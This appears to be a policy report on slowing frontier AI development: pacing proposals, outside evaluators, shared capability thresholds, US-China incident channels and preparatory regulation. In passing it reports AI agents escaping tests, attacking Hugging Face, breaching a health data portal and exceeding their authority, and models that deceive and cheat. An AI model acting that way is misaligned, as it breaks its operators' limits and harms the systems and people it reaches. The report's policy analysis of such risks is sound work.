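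It is harder to know when an improvised pause is over. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but did not state a test for this. On 1 December, Webtekno found it unclear whether the pause was still in force. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would let developers resume only when they reach stated safety thresholds. Outsiders also have trouble judging why a company has slowed down. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a joint safety pause with rivals.

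### Pacing the frontier

The incidents persuaded Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to propose something broader than model-by-model thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic had dropped its firm promise to pause seven months earlier.

He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could become too fast for people to understand the results. He had also seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a disobedient group of agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

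Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. Current models deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. The economic models of waiting support his reasoning if safety research is productive enough and companies actually spend the time on it.

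His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid this. In the third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. He would begin with voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

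Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not have prevented the agents' escape in 2026, which happened before any customer had used them.

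Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the company's lead. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

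### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had carried out part of the first step by mid-October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

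Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Shortly before the METR agreement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets can conflict with reviewing safety, since a detail about how a company trains its models may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging whether they are safe.

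In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have teams of examiners and decades of procedure. Six people reading every incident report, training record and test result would have little time to run their own tests. Krell still preferred this arrangement to none and suggested adding evaluators as the models become more capable.

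METR published its first notable result in November, finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. It is useful that this came from outside the company. But the finding also supports Amodei's argument for a speed limit, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if METR wanted to publish something that embarrassed him.

OpenAI has also begun to admit evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed both companies' commitments but thought neither had delivered everything "employee-like access" implied. Protecting intellectual property turned out to be expensive and annoying, even for well-meaning companies.

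### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. One speed limit would bar a developer from using a new frontier model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would meanwhile try a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it could still use the model for safety and security research.

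Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. Only the longer wait comes close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Both totals overestimate the delay, because researchers can continue working with the previous model while they wait.

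Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants development to stop completely. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to go slightly slower. Amodei considers a complete stop neither possible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. But even people who don't share Häggström's view of the danger may find 14 days short. Amodei himself calls the rule a small first step, and its main use may be to show that a company can follow such a rule at all.

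He also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next large training run from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that staff had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It voluntarily did much of what its 2023 policy might have required, but it can resume training and releases whenever it is satisfied.

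In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog TechTrenches asks how outsiders could know that the delay happened, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. TechTrenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal trouble. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. METR's staff could check the next start date, which would be a modest but useful test of whether embedded evaluators can verify a pause.

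### Thresholds that several companies share

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with room to raise them as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, shared standards are meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind others. This is another if-then commitment, but with one set of thresholds for the whole industry. It would address Anthropic's complaint in February that pausing alone helps the least careful developers.

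A shared threshold requires a common measure, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity changes fairly smoothly as models improve, so a company could see a threshold approaching.

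Perplexity has serious weaknesses, however. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason in steps before it answers. Webtekno adds that the figures OpenAI has shared come from its internal code, so nobody outside can check them. Perplexity also measures only ability, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it exceeded its authority. OpenAI's plan for the first threshold is better suited to that problem because, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), a developer would have to show mainly that people could still monitor the model.

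Altman and Brockman do not name anyone to enforce these limits. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four arrangements, each stricter than the one before. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could hire a common auditor and all pause if any company's model failed the auditor's tests. Finally, the law could require both the tests and the pause. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and OpenAI's proposal would lead at most to an agreement among companies.

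In June 2026 Amodei called for laws that would require outside testing and let an agency block or withdraw dangerous models, much as US aviation authorities can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Mowshowitz supports audits of companies' risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy, so the document that legally binds the company need not be the one it treats as its real plan.

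A law in one country would also leave rivals abroad free to continue, and the first reactions to the idea of an international slowdown were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

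## Should rival states begin with talks on risk or with practical channels?

Thirteen days after Amodei published his call for a slower pace, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither had accepted a slowdown, and they were still competing over chips, models and military power. A warning channel requires much less of rivals than a slowdown, because each can keep developing AI as fast as it likes. But the two countries have to agree on which incidents warrant a warning, and their first attempt to discuss the dangers of AI went badly.

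### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and authorised talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The governments' own accounts fit this. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while Beijing said it had rebuked Washington for restricting Chinese AI (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, 2024).

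Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. In their Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the conversation drifted towards trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Both explanations could be right, since a government that expects a trap has good reason to send diplomats instead of technical experts.

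Six months later, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each government already wanted the policy for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The statement would not rule out a launch that a president orders because an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, since a human would still have made the decision.

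Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. President Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing that May. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covered beef, soybeans and Boeing aircraft but did not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would help keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

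The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reported. Later that week Xi visited Washington, and this time the two governments published almost the same text. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American one. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by the end of November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, though neither text defines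 an incident. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording, but it kept its own.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had published no account of its own by the next day, when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

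Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that chose one target by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. Without a written text, a Chinese officer and an American officer could each follow the agreement as they understood it and accuse the other of breaking it.

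| Meeting | In official statements | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Separate accounts of each side's complaints | Attendees' later descriptions of why the talks stalled |
| **Peru, November 2024** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | A dialogue, according to China; nothing on AI in the US fact sheet | Bessent: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
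| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue, another exchange by the end of November and an incident channel | Bessent: notice of incidents that threaten national security |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | More cooperation on AI, according to China | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

### Is the channel open?

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing a direct channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. By early December there was no public confirmation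 that this round had taken place or that the channel, which the two countries had agreed to build, was ready to use.

The AI talks may both benefit and suffer from being part of the trade negotiations. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, meet often and have other business that neither wants to lose. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two countries extend it, and a quarrel over chips could end both sets of talks. The Geneva meeting drifted towards export controls even though trade was not on its agenda, and the new dialogue is led by the same people who negotiate tariffs.

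### What should the two governments discuss?

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a narrow standing body to deal with incidents. The body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from the companies. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such a dialogue going if it meets regularly, keeps a narrow agenda and gives both of them something they want.

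In July, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed something more modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks, starting with cyberattacks, weapons and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to do anything in return. If American officials explained how they check whether a model can attack a power grid, for example, their Chinese counterparts could adopt the test, improve it or ignore it. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, access to American models and pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights, because each would make the talks look like part of the competition. They also thought it was too early to agree on red lines, but they allowed for unscheduled calls when something urgent happened.

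This approach avoids the trap that Sullivan described, and it could start at once. But exchanging good practice mostly helps governments that already intend to use it. It would also help little in an emergency, when an official needs an answer from someone with authority rather than a better test.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, thought both governments should raise the largest question immediately. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared before the September session, urged them to discuss how people might lose control of frontier models and how to slow development if necessary. The Americans would begin with a technical briefing on the attack on Hugging Face and let the Chinese ask questions. The two sides would then work towards five results:

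- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a regular working group on the pace of development;
- a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, meaning how to make models do what people intend and how to contain them when they don't;
- a joint statement by the presidents.

The September summit produced an agreement to build the first and a date for further talks, which might become the third. The published texts include no definition and no commitment on research, and they do not mention pace. Bessent had already said on 8 September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

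The report's best argument is that the two governments need a shared interest but not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused widespread chaos in China could threaten its rule. Party leaders probably think they can manage their own laboratories, so they have reason to worry about an American one rushing out a model. That would make a briefing on Hugging Face valuable to them, even if they believed nothing else the Americans said.

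But pace is also the subject that raises the most suspicion. Trump said after Shenzhen that the two countries could build safeguards together, and in the same press conference repeated that whoever wins AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That is unlikely to ease Chinese suspicion that a slower pace is meant to preserve an American lead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its advantage.

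Both proposals combine discussion with practical measures. Godek and Elmgren want practical mechanisms, but they start with definitions, which the governments would have to discuss. A telephone link comes first on the Center for American Progress's list, even though it wants the governments to discuss the largest risks. The proposals differ mainly on how much the governments should try to settle at the start.

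### The view from China

The article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, collected views that Chinese scholars published around the May summit. The scholars did not speak for the government, but such scholars help shape the debate in China.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gave advice close to Godek and Elmgren's. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects where the risks are clearly shared, such as testing methods, common terms and communication about incidents. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and suggested that the two sides practise with scenarios.

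Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the nuclear statement of 2024. Other nuclear powers could join it, and China and the United States could specify its requirements in more detail. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would need red lines that both could accept. His proposal is more ambitious than anything MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, but it starts from a statement both presidents have already approved.

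Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China could exchange incident reports and testing methods if treated as an equal, but would not join a risk assessment system that the United States had designed alone. She also wanted the subject kept narrow, so that "AI security" would not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and she wanted developing countries to take part in global governance.

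A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as a signal before the September talks, made similar demands more bluntly. According to a translation by the Center for American Progress, CCTV called on the two sides to first separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also called on the United States to prove that any rules apply to its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. The first demand is useful because both governments need that distinction. The second is partly a debating point, but Washington would find it easier to answer if federal law required American developers to report incidents.

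None of these experts objected to discussing loss of control. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. American delegates heard something very different in Geneva. Mythos and, later, the break-ins by AI agents probably had more to do with the change than a better agenda did. The failure in Geneva is weak evidence against discussing large risks with China today, because the Chinese delegates of 2024 had never seen the danger in practice.

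### Ships and telephones

Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministers signed in January 1998. The two countries' ships and aircraft often met at close range, and the agreement set up regular meetings to discuss safety. The two militaries still hold them. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The officers reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027.

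The 1998 agreement contained no such rules. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on specific conduct at sea, such as not simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships. China and the United States adopted rules of behaviour only in 2014, after 16 years of meetings. That would be far too slow for AI, because companies release new models every few months, though one could count the eventual adoption of rules in favour of starting with a forum.

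Although the forum meets regularly and covers a narrow subject, unrelated political disputes can still interrupt it. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

Its greatest limitation as a model is that it was never meant for emergencies. Officers discuss encounters between ships weeks or months after they happen. The two countries have telephone lines for crises, but those lines have a poor record.

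In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had struck the building by mistake. President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin had had a direct line since 1998, but when Clinton tried to telephone, Jiang didn't take a call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing there with 24 people aboard. Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours.

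The equipment worked in both cases. Jiang had to decide how China would respond before he could usefully talk to Clinton, and a friendly conversation would have made him look weak to an angry public. In 2001, the officials the ambassador called may not have been authorized to say anything. A line is of little use if the person answering must wait for instructions, and an AI incident could be over before the instructions arrive.

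The two defence ministries set up the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. A minister who wants to use it has to request the call in advance (most accounts say 48 hours), so it suits a planned conversation much better than a crisis. The Chinese side can also decline, as it did in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The militaries are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, but Global Times reported no conclusion.

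These precedents support Godek and Elmgren on definitions, routine exchange and review, which the maritime forum does reasonably well. They offer little support on notification, the function that matters most during an incident. AI incidents also pose difficulties that collisions between warships don't. Nobody may know who sent an AI agent, only one side may have noticed it, and it probably belongs to a company, which a government can't command as a navy commands a captain. Godek and Elmgren are therefore right to include companies, although the maritime forum had no need for them.

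### What counts as an incident?

Experts who want a channel disagree about when to use it. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The American proposal in September referred to threats to national security. The table applies each of these tests to four possible events.

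| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious physical or economic harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An agent escapes from a test and copies a foreign company's files** | Yes | Probably not | Open to dispute |
| **An autonomous agent shuts down a hospital by accident** | Yes | Yes | Open to dispute |
| **Thieves steal the weights of a frontier model** | Only if an agent did it | Not yet | Probably |
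| **Faulty AI trading software causes a market crash** | No | Yes | Open to dispute |

Suppose the channel opened with Washington using Chan's test and Beijing using Triolo's. An American AI agent then gets into a Chinese university's computers and copies some files. Washington sees no serious harm and doesn't call. Beijing discovers the intrusion and, given the promise of warning, concludes that the Americans hid it. Without a channel, Beijing would have read very little into the silence. This is quite plausible, because Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached its government's health data portal.

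To decide which incidents warrant a call, governments need some view of what could go wrong. An AI agent's harmless escape warrants a call only if they think escapes are early signs of something worse. The Chinese delegates in Geneva considered runaway AI theoretical, so a list of incidents from that meeting would probably have included terrorist use of AI but not escaped agents. If governments insist on agreeing how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, however, they may never finish the list.

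They can avoid much of this by discussing cases. Officials could take the Hugging Face attack, the Australian breach and a few invented events, and say whether they would expect a call about each. They need to agree on the answer but not the reason. One side might want to hear about escaped agents because it fears losing control of AI, and the other because it fears espionage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained in the VOA article on Shenzhen that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. A few days of joint exercises, of the kind Xiao proposes, would produce some of these scenarios.

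Rival states should therefore begin with a short discussion of cases and use it to open a simple channel. A technical exchange can run alongside, since it requires no concessions. Talks about pace can start whenever both sides are willing, but neither the definition nor the channel should wait for them. A channel only helps once an incident has begun, and some incidents could be too large to contain by telephone. That is a reason to raise pace early as well, but with different staff, so that a quarrel about pace doesn't close the channel.

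### An agent in the port

Suppose that at 2 a.m. one Sunday, the software that directs the cranes at the Chinese port of Ningbo starts sending containers to the wrong ships. By 5 a.m. the port has stopped loading. Engineers find an AI agent in the system. It is running on rented servers in Singapore and apparently uses a model that an American company hosts. The agent could be part of an American military operation, a criminal's tool, or an escapee from a test. Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the US government sent it.

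It is Saturday afternoon in Washington. With 48 hours' notice, the two sides would speak on Tuesday. Suppose instead that somebody answers at once and promises a reply by noon in Ningbo.

An assurance that Washington did not send the agent would be worth little, because a guilty government might give one too. Say that Washington would give it in 90% of cases where it is innocent and 60% of cases where it is guilty. The chance that it is guilty then falls only to

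(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%.

Now suppose the two governments have agreed that an assurance must come with evidence. The American company finds the account, cuts it off, and supplies records that match the port's own logs. An innocent government might manage this by noon in 70% of cases. A guilty one would have to forge the records and give up its attack, so say 5%. If the evidence arrives, the chance of guilt falls to

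(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 3%.

The figures are invented, but the difference between the two results would remain under most changes to them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The most promising answer is evidence that both sides have agreed in advance to accept.

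Silence is dangerous because it can make an innocent government look guilty. In the version with simple assurances, an innocent government fails to reply in 10% of cases and a guilty one in 40%, so if no reply came by noon, the chance of guilt would rise from 30% to 63%. Yet Washington might be silent only because the company hasn't found the account. The governments should therefore agree on a holding reply, which says that the search continues and when the next message will come.

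For the call to help, they must have settled several other things beforehand.

| Question on the night | What both sides must already have agreed |
|---|---|
| **May Ningbo's officials call before they know who did it?** | Suspected AI involvement and disruption of critical infrastructure are enough |
| **Who answers?** | A duty office that is always open and has engineers, interpreters and a route to the leaders |
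| **What does Beijing hand over?** | Times, network addresses and account details, which Washington may use only to find the agent |
| **What must Washington do?** | Question its AI companies within a few hours, using a legal power to make them answer |
| **What does it cost to admit an accident?** | An admission is not a confession of attack, and neither side publishes it without warning the other |
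| **What does Beijing do meanwhile?** | It may defend the port but does not retaliate before the agreed deadline |

The fourth row depends on domestic laws. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Reporting is still voluntary at the federal level in the United States, so officials in Washington could first learn about an escaped agent from the news and have nothing to tell Beijing. Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. That is a problem for the third row, because Beijing would show a rival where its port is weak by describing how the agent got in. The governments could limit what they reveal by exchanging only what the company needs to identify the account.

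The promise in the last row is the hardest to make, because no government likes to commit to restraint while someone is attacking its port. A short deadline makes the promise easier to keep. Melanie Sisson of Brookings also proposes sending the most serious cases, such as interference with nuclear command systems, quickly to both leaders.

The call would achieve less if the places were reversed and an agent using a Chinese open-weight model shut down the port of Long Beach, California. The model's developer would have no account to close and no records to search. Beijing could say that it wasn't responsible, help trace the operator if the trail led to China, and join Washington in asking Singapore to shut down the servers. The two governments would therefore also need Singapore's agreement before an attack happened.

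## Which measures can go ahead before the risks are agreed?

A government facing an attack like the one on the port needs officials who can be reached by telephone and AI companies that are required to share what they know. It can arrange both without first deciding how likely such attacks are. Policymakers call a measure "no-regret" if it is worth taking whichever view of the risk proves right. The UN co-leads used the label for their proposals, but some measures fit it only under assumptions that many people reject.

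### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for acting before there is agreement. They work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, and advise governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building up the ability to regulate it well later. Optionality here means being able to choose among several responses when the time comes. Their argument has four assumptions:

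1. Transformative AI may arrive within ten years. They mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, which benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. It will have military as well as civilian uses, so governments will have to oversee it eventually.
4. Building the capacity for oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

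They don't defend the first assumption. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) writes that even a small chance within about 15 years is enough.

Winter and Bullock use their third assumption to answer people who would leave AI to the market. They have some sympathy for this view, and think overregulating nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear weapons are, the government will step in whatever its economic philosophy, and an unprepared government may do so harshly or incompetently. AI companies therefore have their own reasons to want competent officials.

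Winter and Bullock argue against strict early rules on the grounds that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost immediately. A mistaken rule can also be hard to remove. Winter and Bullock dispute the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit, replying that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies restricted it.

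They rely on what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a case of it.

They propose eight kinds of measure:

- **Information:** developers report test results and security precautions to the government in confidence, and publish what is not sensitive. Auditors later check both the plans and whether the companies follow them.
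- **Whistleblowers:** the law protects employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law.
- **Sharing:** companies may exchange safety information without breaching competition law, and allied governments exchange test results.
- **Testing:** Congress gives the US testing institute a statute, more money and a wider mandate.
- **Security:** the government sets standards for protecting model weights and requires its contractors to meet them.
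- **Staff:** agencies hire faster and pay more, and a reserve corps of private experts can help in an emergency.
- **Flexible rules:** an agency, not the legislature, defines which models count as frontier models.
- **State laws:** Congress does not override them until it has decided on a federal approach.

The case for flexible rules draws on the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed another bill.

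The programme is radical mainly in how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argue that a measure with a 5% chance of even slightly improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify its cost many times over. This reasoning would justify almost any measure. A government with a hundred such proposals and 20 qualified officials would still have to choose among them, and the argument offers no way to rank them.

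### What would the programme cost innovation?

Winter and Bullock say their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. Their best example is the reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never adopted. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. The companies suggested changes, but none objected to the basic idea.

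Emailing such a report takes less work than running the tests, writing up the results and having lawyers check them. If each report takes 500 hours and five companies file four a year, the total is 10,000 hours, or about six full-time employees for the whole industry. That is a very small amount of work for companies of this size, and they would run most of the tests anyway.

Other items on the list are more burdensome. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are not quite as light as reports. A test that has to finish before a model's release also delays it. If competitors would overtake a model eight weeks after it was ready for release, a two-week test would cut its time in the lead by a quarter.

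A less visible drawback of flexible definitions is that they make a start-up's future less predictable, which investors may well dislike. According to Winter and Bullock, legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to the California bill to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. If an agency can move the threshold, the government keeps its options open, but start-ups lose that assurance.

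Nobody seems to have measured these costs. Winter and Bullock argue from what the duties would require and give no figures from companies' accounts. *Radical Optionality* (2026), an announcement by their institute, LawAI, is a little more careful and says only that the costs would not be significant. Large developers have kept releasing models rapidly in the first year of California's disclosure law, which is some evidence that the costs are low. The pauses that summer followed break-ins by the companies' own agents, not any duty to disclose. But one year of evidence from a handful of companies is too little to detect a small effect.

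### Who benefits, and when does the waiting end?

A sceptic could say that the programme suits the AI industry very well, because taxpayers cover most of the cost and companies get better-informed regulators without new limits on their products. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested a larger role for government testing. A measure can still be useful when it costs companies little and has their support. Winter and Bullock also disagree with much of the industry on state laws, which they would keep until there is a federal replacement. They ask people who want stricter rules to support these measures and keep campaigning for more. However, legislators might pass only these easier measures and consider the subject closed.

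Governments could also misuse their new capacity. Winter and Bullock warn that regulators who have new powers may start to see problems that aren't there. They take this risk seriously because of the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

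Their other measures are safer but could still do harm. An office that learns of a software flaw from a developer's report might pass it to the intelligence services instead of to the people who could repair it. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to prevent abuses. One reader of Bullock's article replied that political control was the problem. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which the reader thought would make it very difficult to build an expert staff.

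The most serious gap is that nobody has said when governments should use the option. Winter and Bullock want them to act if it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but Bullock admits that people may disagree about when that is. A government could therefore prepare well and still wait until it was too late.
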